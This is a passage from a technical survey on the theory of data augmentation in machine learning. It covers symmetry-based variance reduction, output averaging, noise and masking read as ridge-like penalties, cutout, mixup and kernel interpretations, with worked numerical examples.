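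Chen and colleagues simulated a vector of 100 noisy measurements whose true values read the same backwards as forwards. Averaging the vector with its reverse cut the mean squared error per entry from about 1 to about one half, as expected from averaging two independent measurements of the same thing. They compare the lemma to the Rao-Blackwell theorem in statistics, under which averaging away details that carry no information about the target improves an estimate. When invariance is exact, an example's position on its orbit is such a detail.

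The guarantee for estimators applies when estimates are computed first and then averaged, but practitioners usually add the transformed copies to the data set and compute one estimate from all of them. Huang et al. (2022) analyse this procedure in *Gaussian and Non-Gaussian Universality of Data Augmentation*. They characterise exactly when it reduces the variance of simple averages and risks, and show that it can increase the variance of non-linear estimators.

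### When the symmetry is only approximate

Data distributions are rarely exactly invariant in practice. For example, most photos of shoes show them upright. Chen and colleagues therefore extend the lemma to distributions that change slightly under the group, where augmentation introduces a bias.

Suppose we estimate the mean of a quantity with variance 1 from n measurements, assuming that sign-flipping is a symmetry, so that each value is as likely as its negative. Averaging the estimate over the two signs always gives 0. If the true mean is 0.1, the symmetry is false, and this estimate has a squared error of 0.01 for any n, while the ordinary average of the measurements has a mean squared error of 1/n. With 25 measurements, using the false symmetry reduces the error from 0.04 to 0.01. With 100 measurements the two errors are equal, and with 400 the false symmetry raises the error from 0.0025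 to 0.01.

The general result has the same shape. Chen and colleagues measure the departure from symmetry by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance by which one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into another. Let W be this distance between the distributions of an estimate before and after a transformation of the data, averaged over the group. Let V be the variance of the estimate within orbits, and M the largest size the estimate can have. Averaging then changes the mean squared error by −V, give or take at most

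W × (W + 2|bias| + 4M),

where the bias is that of the original estimate. Averaging is certain to help if V exceeds this quantity, and W = 0 brings back the exact lemma. For models fitted by minimising a loss, they find that the squared bias stays the same size as the data grow, while the saving in variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A slightly false symmetry is therefore most useful when data are scarce.

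### What the augmented loss fixes

So far f has been a given function. Training chooses f, and the augmented loss limits that choice less than one might expect.

Suppose the network can represent any function, the loss is the squared loss, and training uses every transformation in the group. A random transformation sends a training example to a uniformly random point of its orbit. If k training examples share an orbit, each point of the orbit is paired with all k labels equally often, and the best output there is their mean. The minimiser is therefore constant on the orbit of every training point. With images, k is almost always 1, so the function returns the training label at every rotation of the training image. If an upside-down 6 in a set of handwritten digits exactly matched a 9, the two would share an orbit, and the function would give each label half the weight.

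Symmetry augmentation constrains the learned function f only at the training points and their transformed copies. With 10,000 pictures and four rotations, the augmented loss depends on the values of f at no more than 40,000 points in a 784-dimensional space. In the plane, with all rotations, one training point at radius 1 with label 0 and another at radius 2 with label 1 fix f only on two circles. At radius 1.5, f could return 0 to the north and 7 to the south without changing the loss. Gaussian noise can reach every point of the space, so the noisy loss determines its minimiser everywhere, even if that function mostly returns the label of the nearest training point.

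Linear models are an exception. Lyle and colleagues prove that, for a strictly convex loss and a group that acts linearly on the inputs, the linear model with the lowest augmented loss is invariant at every input. Suppose the group swaps two inputs and a model has weights 3 and 1. Averaging the weights over the group gives 2 and 2, which lowers the augmented loss because the loss is strictly convex, so no model with unequal weights can be the best one. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, show that full augmentation with a ridge penalty also gives an invariant model, with exactly the same weights as allowing only invariant weights from the start.

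No such guarantee exists for non-linear networks. Lyle and colleagues trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) or on clothing (Fashion-MNIST), augmented with rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, and measured how much the outputs varied over the four rotations of an image. The variance became low on new images from the same collection, so the networks had extended the invariance beyond the orbits they trained on. But the digit network's invariance did not extend to clothing, where its variance rose as its variance on digits fell.

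### Three ways to use a symmetry

Lyle and colleagues distinguish three ways to give a model a known symmetry:

- *Augmenting the training data.* This works with any ordinary network.
- *Averaging the outputs.* The model runs on every transformed version of an input and returns the mean, which is the operator O in practice. The result is exactly invariant if the average covers the whole group, but each prediction then costs |G| runs of the model. A random sample of transformations is cheaper and gives approximate invariance.
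- *Building the symmetry into the architecture.* The designer uses equivariant layers followed by an invariant one, so that no setting of the weights can break the symmetry. Each kind of group needs its own design. Ordinary convolutional networks have approximate equivariance to shifts built in, but not to rotations.

Built-in symmetry has the advantage of holding exactly throughout training (*Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, 2025). Augmentation leaves the network's parameters free, but the resulting symmetry is only approximate (*Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, 2026). Built-in symmetry is also easier to analyze theoretically, because the effect of augmentation depends on how training unfolds (*Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2026).

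Lawrence and colleagues give a short proof that augmenting the data is pointless for a network with the symmetry built in. Whatever its weights, such a network has the same loss on a picture and on its rotated copy. The gradients are then the same too, so rotating each training picture by a different amount doesn't change the path that training takes from given starting weights. The network also can't learn anything from the way pictures are usually oriented.

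### Augmentation compared with output averaging

Lyle and colleagues conclude that averaging outputs is better than augmentation, which is better than doing nothing. Their first argument is that, for any function f and any convex loss, the loss of the averaged output is no higher than the average loss on the separate copies. With the squared loss, the difference is the variance of the outputs across the copies, so the shoe's loss falls from 0.11 to 0.09. The inequality holds on every data set, and the averaged model's loss also varies less from one data set to another.

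The loss must be convex for this to hold. Lyle and colleagues give a counterexample for the zero-one loss, which only counts mistakes. A simpler one is a classifier that labels an image "shoe" when its score exceeds 0.5, and that gives four rotations of a shoe image scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. It is right on three of the four, but the average score is 0.475, so the averaged classifier is wrong on all of them.

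The second argument uses PAC-Bayes bounds, which are upper limits on the error on new data, computed from the training error and a penalty for how far training has moved the model from a starting guess. The guess and the trained result are both probability distributions over functions, and the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them. Orbit averaging turns many functions into the same invariant one, so it cannot increase this divergence. Lyle and colleagues give the example of yes-or-no functions of k binary inputs. For k = 10 there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions, but only 2¹¹ of them ignore the order of the inputs, because those depend only on how many inputs are 1. In their toy learning rule, 100 different training inputs give a penalty of 100 bits for the full set of functions and at most 11 bits for the invariant ones.

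They prove that the usual bound remains valid with augmentation but gets no lower, while the bound for output averaging is lower or equal. An ordering of upper limits does not guarantee the same ordering of the errors themselves. To test whether the bounds are informative, they trained three networks on ModelNet10, a set of household objects stored as lists of points, where the order of the points is irrelevant:

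| Network | Training error | Test error | KL penalty | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.002 | 0.65 | 24,957 | 1.75 |
| Partly order-invariant | 0.172 | 0.248 | 1,992 | 0.67 |
| Fully order-invariant | 0.24 | 0.245 | 944 | 0.533 |

The fully connected network memorised its training set and failed on new objects. Its error bound of 1.75 is uninformative, since no error rate exceeds 1. The bounds fall as invariance increases, but full invariance hardly improved the test error over partial invariance. The invariant networks had the symmetry built in and took a maximum over points instead of a mean, so the experiment is better evidence that invariance helps than that output averaging does.

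The convexity argument also leaves out a practical question. It compares one function with its own average, but a practitioner may want to know whether to augment during training or to train normally and average afterwards. Lawrence and colleagues answer this for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, more examples than inputs and an invariant true function. Let n be the number of examples, d the number of weights, and d₀ the number of weights that remain free once the model has to be invariant. If the data are symmetric, the expected errors, as multiples of the label noise variance, are:

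| Method | Expected error | With n = 50, d = 20, d₀ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | d/(n − d − 1) | 0.69 |
| Ordinary regression, then averaging | d₀/(n − d − 1) | 0.34 |
| Full augmentation | d₀/(n − d₀ − 1) | 0.26 |

Augmentation does better because it fits only 10 free weights. Averaging after training removes the 10 unwanted directions, but the noise from fitting all 20 weights has already affected the other 10. The two methods can be combined. Lyle and colleagues recommend either augmentation or averaging over a few sampled transformations during training, and averaging when the model is in use.

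Averaging during training can lead to over-fitting or make a network depend on the averaging. When Lyle and colleagues trained a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST with exact averaging over four rotations, the gradients became steadier and the training loss fell, but the network over-fitted. When they used rotations in one-degree steps and included only a sample of them in each average, the network came to depend on the averaging. The loss of its individual outputs rose during training, and only the average did well. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, saw a similar dependence in a small exploratory study with points in the plane. A network that averaged its outputs over rotated copies during training missed the accuracy target on single inputs in cases where an invariant network reached it. When it also averaged at test time, it matched the invariant network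 exactly, as expected, because the two then carry out the same computation.

On real data, the ranking of the methods varies with the task. Lawrence and colleagues predicted properties of 7,211 small molecules from the QM7b data set, with rotations as the group. For the dipole moment, a vector that rotates with the molecule, the error in thousandths of an atomic unit was 100 without any use of symmetry, 52 with augmentation in training, 43 with averaging over random rotations and 41 with built-in symmetry. For the polarisability, a single number that rotation leaves unchanged, the errors were 7.2, 5.5, 5.3 and 6.8 in the same order, so built-in symmetry helped least. The network with built-in symmetry also had a different design from the others, which may account for part of the gap.

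The benefit of augmentation in training also depends on data being scarce. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Diagonal Symmetrization of Neural Network Solvers for the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation*, trained networks to describe the electrons in a solid. Such a network generates its own training samples quickly, and computing gradients takes most of the time, so a step with 1,000 fresh samples took about as long as one with 90 samples and 12 transformed copies of each, roughly 2.5 seconds. Copies of one sample resemble each other more than fresh samples do, so for the same computing time augmentation could destabilise training and give worse results. Averaging the trained network's outputs still helped, and in one case the averaged network performed nearly as well as one trained with ten times as much computation.

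## One framework for both, with random erasing and mixup

For a linear model, one formula covers noise, masking and rotations.

### The mean and the covariance of the copies

A linear model predicts f(x) = wᵀx, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Write μ(x) for the average copy of x, and C(x) for the covariance matrix of the copies, which gives their scatter in every direction. The average prediction over the copies is wᵀμ(x) and the variance of the prediction is wᵀC(x)w. Putting both into the exact split of the augmented loss and averaging over n examples gives

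augmented loss = average of (wᵀμ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + wᵀCw,

where C is the average of the matrices C(xᵢ). So training on altered copies is the same as ordinary regression on the average copies, plus a penalty on the weights. Lin and colleagues start from this formula, whose minimum is

w = (MᵀM + nC)⁻¹Mᵀy,

where the rows of the matrix M are the average copies and y is the list of labels.

Two augmentations with the same mean and covariance therefore train the same linear model, even if their copies look very different. Lin and colleagues note that Gaussian noise with a suitable covariance can match the penalty of any augmentation. In a linear model, such noise can have the same effect as blanking random pixels.

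Masking blanks each feature with some probability β. In the version that Lin and colleagues mostly study, it also divides the surviving features by 1 − β, so that the average copy equals the original. Salt-and-pepper noise does the same but puts a random number where masking puts a zero. For a feature with mean zero and variance v, the formula gives:

| Augmentation | Average copy of the feature | Penalty on its squared weight |
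|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | unchanged | σ² |
| Masking, rescaled | unchanged | βv/(1 − β) |
| Salt-and-pepper, rescaled | unchanged | βv/(1 − β) + βσ²/(1 − β)² |
| Random sign flips | 0 | v |

Noise gives the ridge penalty again, the same on every weight, while the masking penalty grows with the variance of the feature.

Sign flips form a group with two members, "flip" and "leave alone", and the other groups in the symmetry account work the same way. Averaging an input's copies over the full group leaves only the part of the input that the group does not change. The weights can be split into an invariant part and a remainder. The remainder does not affect the predictions for the average copies, so it cannot help fit the labels, but it makes the predictions vary across the copies, which adds to the penalty. The best remainder is therefore zero, however small the penalty is, provided the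 training orbits vary in every direction that the group affects, so full augmentation makes a linear model invariant at every input. Noise does not change the average copy, so every weight can still help fit the labels, and noise only shrinks it.

Lin and colleagues warn that an augmentation can preserve the data distribution exactly and still lead to poor generalisation when there are more features than examples. Their example replaces a Gaussian input x with (x + x′)/√2, where x′ is an independent draw from the same distribution. Half of the variance of the augmented input then comes from an unrelated input, but the label is still that of x. Rotating an image of a shoe doesn't mix in another input, so the example is weak evidence against augmentation with a group that keeps the labels correct.

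### Two features

Suppose the inputs have two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25, and data are plentiful. If the augmented copies of each input average to the original, each learned weight equals the true weight times v/(v + penalty), where v is the feature's variance.

- Noise with σ² = 0.25 multiplies the weights by 4/4.25 = 0.94 and 0.25/0.5 = 0.50. The weak feature loses half of its weight and the strong one almost nothing.
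- Masking with β = 0.2 has penalties of 1 and 0.0625. The factors are 4/5 and 0.25/0.3125, which are both 0.8.
- Random sign flips of the second feature set its weight to 0. The first feature is the same in every copy, so its weight stays as it was.

Salt-and-pepper noise falls between noise and masking. With β = 0.2 and replacement values of variance 0.8, it adds 0.25 to each masking penalty, and the factors become 0.76 and 0.44.

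Without rescaling, the average masked copy is only 0.8 times the original, so a model needs larger weights to reach the same labels. In this example the increase exactly cancels the penalty, and both factors are 1. Lin and colleagues derive a higher upper limit on the regression error for masking without rescaling, and conclude that practitioners should correct the average copy in regression tasks. In the two-feature example, however, masking without rescaling gives the lower error, so a higher limit need not mean a higher error.

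### Why masking evens out the spectrum

The spectrum of a data set is the list of its variances along uncorrelated directions (the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix). Real data usually have a few large eigenvalues and a long tail of small ones. Lin and colleagues show that augmentation acts like ridge regression of a fixed strength on data with an altered spectrum. Dividing each feature by the square root of its penalty gives the data this altered spectrum.

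In the two-feature example, dividing each feature's variance by its penalty turns 4 and 0.25 into 16 and 1 under noise, so their ratio stays 16 to 1. Under masking, both become 4, because the masking penalty is proportional to each feature's variance.

A flat spectrum does little harm when examples greatly outnumber features, but it can badly hurt a model with more features than examples. Such a model can fit the training labels in many ways, and ridge regression picks the one with the smallest weights. That solution relies mainly on the high-variance directions, which works well if the signal lies there. The many weak directions also help by absorbing noise in the labels without affecting new predictions much. Lin and colleagues express this as two conditions on the spectrum. It must fall quickly enough to preserve the signal, and its tail must be long enough to dilute the noise. Masking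 dilutes the noise very well but preserves the signal poorly.

Their bound puts numbers on this. Write ψ = β/(1 − β), and let p be the number of features. Up to constant factors, masking costs the model at most a share

(ψn + p)² / (n² + (ψn + p)²)

of the signal. With β = 0.2 and n = 1,000 examples, the share is 11% for 100 features and 99% for 10,000 features. The variance is small in both cases. A theory built for few features, such as the variance-reduction argument of Chen and colleagues, would miss the difference.

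The penalty depends on the training data, so the model is not quite an ordinary ridge regression and is harder to analyze. Lin and colleagues prove that the penalty is close to its expected value, with a relative error of about √(log n / n) for masking. Their bound is then tight as long as p is much smaller than n².

They also simulated noise, masking and a new augmentation of their own, which rotates the list of features by a fixed angle in many random planes at once. On a picture of a shoe, this would scramble the pixels rather than turn the shoe. When all features had the same variance, the three methods did about equally well. When each feature's variance was 0.95 times the one before, noise and random rotation did better than masking, with each method at its best setting. Noise needed careful tuning in regression, while the other two worked over their whole range of settings, probably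 because their strength adjusts to the scale of the data.

Very weak augmentation also has an effect, which depends on its type. Take a single training example with features 2 and 0.5 and label 1. Many pairs of weights fit it exactly. As the noise level goes to zero, the trained weights approach the pair with the smallest sum of squares, about 0.47 and 0.12, so the first feature supplies 94% of the prediction. As the masking probability goes to zero, the trained weights instead minimise the sum of squared weights, each multiplied by its feature's variance. These weights are 0.25 and 1, and each feature supplies exactly half of the prediction. Lin and colleagues found this gap between weak masking and ordinary least squares in simulations too.

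### Cutout and random erasing

Cutout blanks one block of k neighbouring features out of p, so each feature is blanked with probability k/p, and each squared weight gets the same penalty as under masking with β = k/p. Because cutout blanks neighbours together, it also adds cross-terms to the covariance of the copies. Each cross-term is proportional to the product of two features, and these products average to zero over the data when the features are uncorrelated. Lin and colleagues prove that, in this case, cutout and masking have the same error up to constant factors in both regression and classification.

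The proof requires the block size k to be at most of order √(n/log p). For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that is about 95 pixels, ignoring an unknown constant factor. The largest rectangles in random erasing cover 314 pixels.

Neighbouring pixels in real images are also strongly correlated, which changes the comparison. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their sum and difference directions are uncorrelated, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. Masking the pixels independently with β = 0.2 puts a penalty of 0.25 on each squared weight, the same as noise with σ² = 0.25. This multiplies the fitted weight by 0.88 along the sum and 0.29 along the difference. Blanking both pixels together with the same probability multiplies both by 0.8. So on correlated pixels, the block method evens out the spectrum by shrinking both directions equally, while masking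 single pixels acts like noise and shrinks the low-variance direction more.

Random erasing fills its rectangle with random values, so the closest case in the theory is salt-and-pepper noise applied to blocks, which has a cutout penalty plus a noise penalty. The rectangles vary in size, so the penalty is averaged over many block sizes.

Lin and colleagues analysed masking that blanks the features carrying the signal with one probability and the rest with another. Masking the irrelevant features more heavily lowers the bias, whereas doing the same to the signal features makes the bound on the bias as large as the error of a model that always predicts zero. They confirmed the pattern in simulations with 128 features, of which only one was relevant.

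### Classification forgives what regression does not

A classifier with two classes needs only the sign of wᵀx, so shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change its predictions. Lin and colleagues give the extreme example of an augmentation that doubles every input. The trained weights are then half as large, which makes regression predictions on the original inputs half what they should be but leaves every predicted class the same.

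The two-feature example shows how far the two tasks can diverge. Let the true weights both be 1 and the features Gaussian, and let the class be the sign of the true output. The errors below come only from the effect of augmentation on the weights:

| Augmentation | Factors on the weights | Mean squared error | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ² = 0.25 | 0.94 and 0.50 | 0.08 | 3.6% |
| Masking, β = 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.17 | 0% |
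| Flips of the second feature | 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 7.8% |

Noise is best for regression and masking is best for classification. The flips do worst because the symmetry does not hold here. If the true weight of the second feature were 0, the flips would do no harm and would remove the need to estimate that weight.

For Gaussian data with a single relevant feature, Lin and colleagues find that the classification error is

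½ − (1/π) arctan(S/N),

where S is the strength of the relevant feature in the trained model and N is the combined strength of all the others. If S equals N, the error is 25%, and if S is ten times N, it is about 3%. Only the ratio counts. Very strong noise shrinks S and N together, and what remains of the weights points in the direction of the plain correlation between features and labels. Lin and colleagues prove that if the variances of the features decay geometrically, one can let the noise grow without limit and then add data until the classification error goes to zero. The regression error in the same limit is that of a model that always predicts zero. The same is true of masking with β close to 1, provided there are many more examples than features.

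They conclude that augmentation is easier to tune for classification, and in their classification simulations the settings for noise, masking and random rotation all made fairly little difference. This fits the wide use of heavy augmentation in image classification, though the theorems assume one relevant feature that is independent of the rest, which photographs don't have.

### Kernels and frozen networks

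The formula still holds when the linear model uses any fixed features of the input, including the outputs of a network whose weights no longer change. The mean and covariance are then taken over the features of the copies. Dao and colleagues use this to describe augmentation as a change in the similarity function (the kernel) of a kernel method. To a first approximation, training on altered copies replaces the kernel K(x, x′) with its average over all pairs of one copy of x and one of x′.

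Suppose a kernel gives a similarity of 1 to identical pictures and 0 to any two different pictures among the four rotated shoes. Of the 16 pairs of rotations, 4 match, so the averaged similarity between any two of the shoes is 4/16 = 0.25. The averaged kernel no longer distinguishes an upright shoe from an upside-down one. It is exactly invariant when the augmentations form a group. Averaging over other augmentations, such as small rotations or blur, still makes copies more alike. The variance of the predictions across copies then adds a second-order correction.

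Dao and colleagues also reach kernels by another route. They model augmentation as a chain of random alterations, with some chance at each step of starting again from an original example. They then give a new input the majority label among its nearest neighbours in this endless stream of copies. In the limit, the method is a weighted vote of the original examples, with weights from a kernel that depends only on the alterations. This vote resembles the Gaussian-weighted average that noise training approximates, but it allows many other alterations, as long as the chain is statistically the same when run backwards.

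Dao and colleagues tested the approximations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with rotations, crops and blur. On MNIST, combining the averaged features with the variance penalty cut disagreement with a fully augmented model by a factor of six to nine compared with the penalty alone. With a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, averaging the features changed the model very little. They suggest that the variance penalty may dominate in networks that learn their own features.

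The averaged kernel also saves computing time, since one can rotate the features once instead of rotating every image. On MNIST with rotated test images, this reached 97.6% accuracy in 54 seconds. Ordinary augmentation took 220 seconds to reach the same accuracy, and training without augmentation gave 96.1%. The same idea can be applied to a network by averaging the copies' activations at some layer and continuing with the average. Averaging at one of the later layers kept 92% of the accuracy gain and saved 30% of the computation. Averaging before the first layer gave almost no gain, which is a reason for caution about theories that expand a network's output around the original pixels.

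### An exact error formula

Lin and colleagues give bounds that hold up to constant factors. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) gives a formula for the test error itself. The formula applies to frozen features with a trained last layer when the number of features and the number of examples grow together. The training loss is a weighted mix of the ordinary loss and the augmented loss, with weight *a* on the augmented part, plus a ridge penalty of strength *k*. The average of the augmented copies may differ from the original example, and the augmentation may alter the labels.

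In the simplest case the features are the right ones, the average copy equals the original and the labels stay fixed. The trained weights then behave like

w̄ = (bΣ + aC + kI)⁻¹ bΣw*,

where Σ is the covariance of the features, w* holds the true weights and I is the identity matrix. The test error is

(1 + δ) × [(w̄ − w*)ᵀΣ(w̄ − w*) + variance of the label noise].

The numbers b and δ correct for limited data. With unlimited data, b is 1 and δ is 0, and setting a = 1 and k = 0 then recovers the factors in the two-feature example. With limited data, b is below 1, which gives the penalties more weight, and δ is above 0, which increases the whole error. Augmentation helps most when C is large in directions that do not matter for the labels and small along w*.

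The formula becomes exact as the data grow with k held fixed. At realistic data sizes the proof guarantees little, because its error term is of order k^(−9/2)/√n, which is a billion divided by √n at k = 0.01. The evidence that the formula works in practice comes from simulations, where it closely matched the measured errors for every k from 0.01 to 1.

In the settings that Lin and colleagues study, stronger regularisation raises the bias. In their simulations, Morisset and colleagues generated labels with one random network and fitted them using the features of a different one, so the model could never match the truth. Salt-and-pepper noise lowered the variance, and the bias unexpectedly hardly changed over a broad range of noise strengths, rising clearly only at unrealistic ones.

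Their explanation is that a model with the wrong features already has a large bias, so the extra bias is negligible by comparison. Suppose the labels in the two-feature example also contained a term of variance 2 that the features cannot express. Noise would then raise the squared bias from 2 to 2.08. A shift in the average copy can also offset the penalty. This happens in masking without rescaling, where the bias does not rise even though the features are right.

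Morisset and colleagues also tested the formula on handwritten digits. They cut a 5-by-5 patch from the centre of each MNIST image and trained a linear model to predict the 25 missing pixels from the other 759. Noise, masking and salt-and-pepper noise all beat plain ridge regression when examples were scarce. Most of the gain came from lower variance, with a limited increase in bias. The formula's predictions nearly matched the measurements on raw pixels but were less accurate with non-linear features, mainly near the peak of the error curve. Computing it requires statistics of the whole data distribution, so practitioners can't yet use it to predict whether an augmentation will help on a given data set.

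### Mixup as shrinkage and noise

Mixup changes the labels along with the inputs, so the penalty wᵀCw does not capture its full effect. The formula of Morisset and colleagues includes another term, the covariance between the copies and their labels, which counteracts the penalty. Their theorem assumes that the randomness in the augmentation is independent of the training set, which excludes mixing partners drawn from that set, but the algebra for this case is easy to do directly.

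Take a linear model, the squared loss and data with mean zero, and mix every example with a random partner at λ = 0.7. The average copy is 0.7x and its average label is 0.7y. The partner contributes the rest, which scatters the copies with covariance 0.09Σ. The labels scatter in step with them, by 0.09 times the average of xy. The best weights therefore satisfy

(0.49 + 0.09) Σw = (0.49 + 0.09) × average of xy.

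The factor of 0.58 cancels, so the weights are the same as without mixup. This holds for any distribution of λ, because a linear model's error on a blend of two examples is the same blend of its two errors. Mixup can only change a model if the model or the loss is curved.

*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020), by Zhang, Deng and colleagues, analyzes what mixup does in the curved case. (They are a different group from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, who introduced mixup.) The paper first rewrites mixup as an augmentation that keeps the label. Cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so the loss for a picture that is 0.7 shoe and 0.3 T-shirt equals 0.7 times the loss for "shoe" plus 0.3 times the loss for "T-shirt". Using the full label "shoe" with probability 0.7 and "T-shirt" with probability 0.3 therefore gives the same average loss. Mixup then amounts to fading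 a random partner into each picture while keeping the picture's own label. If mixup draws λ uniformly between 0 and 1, the picture's own weight in this version averages two-thirds, because a picture with a larger weight is more likely to have its label chosen.

Their second step is a Taylor expansion around the original picture, like Bishop's for noise. For a yes-or-no classifier with score f, write q for the predicted probability, x̄ for the average training input and r for a random partner. The ordinary loss gains three terms:

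- (average of 1 − λ) × (q − y) × ∇fᵀ(x̄ − x), which depends on the slope of the score towards the centre of the data.
- ½ (average of (1 − λ)²) × q(1 − q) × ∇fᵀS∇f, where S is the average of (r − x)(r − x)ᵀ over the partners. This is a gradient penalty.
- ½ (average of (1 − λ)²) × (q − y) × the average of (r − x)ᵀH(r − x), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. This is a curvature term, and like Bishop's it can be negative.

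The averages use the label-keeping version of λ, and for uniform λ they are 1/3 and 1/6. The slope term is positive for a shoe whose score falls on the way to the centre of the data, so it discourages steep drops. This term shrinks as the classifier becomes certain of the right answer. Mixup's gradient penalty applies to slopes along the differences between training examples, whereas noise penalises slopes equally in every direction. If a pixel has the same value in every training image, mixup does not penalise the slope with respect to that pixel.

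The expansion assumes small changes, but mixup moves a picture on average a third of the way to an unrelated one. Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested the approximation by training logistic regression and a two-layer network on both the approximate loss and the true one, and the loss curves were close. Their data set, two interlocking half-moons, has only two dimensions, so we can infer little about photographs from this test.

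For logistic regression and similar models on centred data, they simplify the three terms to a single penalty proportional to wᵀΣw. This penalty has the same form as the one from rescaled masking on uncorrelated features, and it is heaviest in the directions where the data vary most. They argue that mixup therefore adapts to the true dimension of the data. If the images varied in only 20 of 784 directions, their limit on over-fitting would be about six times lower than the one that similar methods give for ridge regression. But a ridge model also gives no weight to directions in which the training data never vary, so the lower limit may not mean that mixup performs better.

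The simplification has two further weaknesses. First, it rescales each blend to give the original picture its full weight, which removes the shrinkage that cancelled the penalty in linear regression. Second, the strength of the penalty is the average of (1 − λ)²/λ², where mixup draws λ from a Beta distribution with a parameter α. This average is infinite unless α is above 1, and uniform λ, a common choice, has α = 1. The three separate terms do not have this second problem.

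Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, sort the same loss differently. Each blend belongs to whichever of its two pictures has the larger weight, so λ is always at least one half, and for uniform λ it averages 0.75. The average copy of a picture is then

x̄ + 0.75 (x − x̄),

and its average label moves towards the average label by the same factor. In a data set with ten equally common classes, the shoe's label for "shoe" falls from 1 to 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.775. On top of this shrinkage, each copy has random perturbations of the input and the label, which average to zero. The softened labels discourage extreme confidence, and the perturbed inputs make the function less steep.

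A network trained with mixup learns from pictures that lie, on average, closer to the centre of the data than real ones, so Carratino and colleagues recommend shrinking test pictures toward that centre too. They report that this one-line code change improves accuracy and makes the network's confidence better calibrated.

### What networks learn from erasing and mixing

The methods came before the theory, and no linear theory predicts the size of the gains they produced. In 2017, the year random erasing appeared, DeVries and Taylor's *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* reported error rates of 2.56% on CIFAR-10 and 15.20% on the 100-class CIFAR-100, both records at the time. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues found that mixup lowered the error of one residual network from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100.

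Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) later studied which features of an image a network comes to rely on. In *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, they analysed a two-layer convolutional network and showed that augmentations that rearrange parts of the input help it learn the features that matter for the class. The benefit is greater in non-linear models than in linear ones.

Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, studied artificial data in which some features that identify a class are common and others are rare. A two-layer network trained without augmentation learned only the common ones. Cutout made it learn some rarer ones too, because the network has to use the rest of the picture when a common feature is blanked. CutMix, which pastes a block of one picture into another and mixes the labels, made it learn all the features, even the rarest,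 to a similar degree. Weak masking does something like this in the linear example with features 2 and 0.5, where it divides the prediction equally between the strong feature and the weak one.

*The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) similarly finds that standard training on data of this type learns the common features and misses the rare ones, while mixup learns both, and that most of the benefit comes early in training. It also tests the usual explanation that mixup works by making a network behave linearly between examples. Networks trained with different mixing weights for inputs and labels, which breaks that linear relation, did about as well as those trained with standard mixup.

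## Whether noise can be read as an invariance

For a linear model, noise multiplies each weight by a factor between 0 and 1, while random sign flips, which form a group, can remove a weight completely. Leen describes noise as a random translation, which suggests that noise and symmetry augmentation work by the same mechanism, but Chen and colleagues deny this. Translations form a group, but no useful function is invariant to all of them.

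### From shifts to constant functions

Adding a fixed list of 784 numbers to a picture is a translation in the space of pictures. (Moving the shoe sideways within its frame is a different operation, which carries brightness values from one pixel to another.) Suppose f is invariant to every such translation. Take any two pictures, say a shoe a and a T-shirt b. The translation by b − a turns the shoe into the T-shirt, so

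f(b) = f(a + (b − a)) = f(a).

Since a and b could be any two pictures, f gives the same output for all pictures. In the terminology of *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks* (2018), the translations act transitively, meaning that for any two points, some translation takes one to the other. The whole space is then a single orbit, and an invariant function is constant on each orbit.

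A function can be invariant to a smaller group of translations without being constant. A lemma in *Scalars are universal* (2021) states that if a function of several points stays the same when all the points move by one common vector, it can depend only on the differences between the points. If we treat the picture's 784 brightness values as 784 points on a line, the common shift makes the whole picture brighter or darker. The differences between pixels stay the same, and they are enough to recognise a shoe. With additive noise, the picture is instead a single point in 784 dimensions. There are no other points to compare it with, so a function that is invariant to every shift must be constant.

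The augmented loss has the same problem. One of its two parts is the variance of the prediction across noisy copies. Gaussian noise can move an input anywhere, so even for a single training example this variance is zero only if f has the same value almost everywhere. For a linear model the variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, so it is zero only when every weight is zero. Fitting the labels therefore conflicts with removing the variance. With training points at 0 and 1, labels 0 and 1, and σ = 0.5, no function gets the augmented loss below about 0.11, and always predicting 0.5, which has no variance, gives 0.25.

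Rotations of the plane create no such conflict between fitting the labels and being invariant. If one training point lies at distance 1 from the origin with label 0, and another at distance 2 with label 1, then the function r − 1, where r is the distance from the origin, fits both labels and has zero variance across all rotated copies of each point.

For images, the conflict can be too small to notice. If the nearest T-shirt is 10 away from the shoe and σ is 0.5, about one noisy copy in 10²³ crosses the midpoint between them. A function that is flat around each picture and jumps halfway between them fits the labels with practically no variance. But it isn't invariant to translations, because a long enough translation turns the shoe into the T-shirt and changes the output.

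### Noise in directions that do not matter

The argument above depends on the noise reaching every direction. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of additive noise that doesn't. The noise comes only from the null space of a linear function f, the set of shifts that leave its output unchanged. For f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, these are the multiples of (4, −3), because 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. The noise moves each point along a line on which f is constant. The orbits are parallel lines, and f can take a different value on each one.

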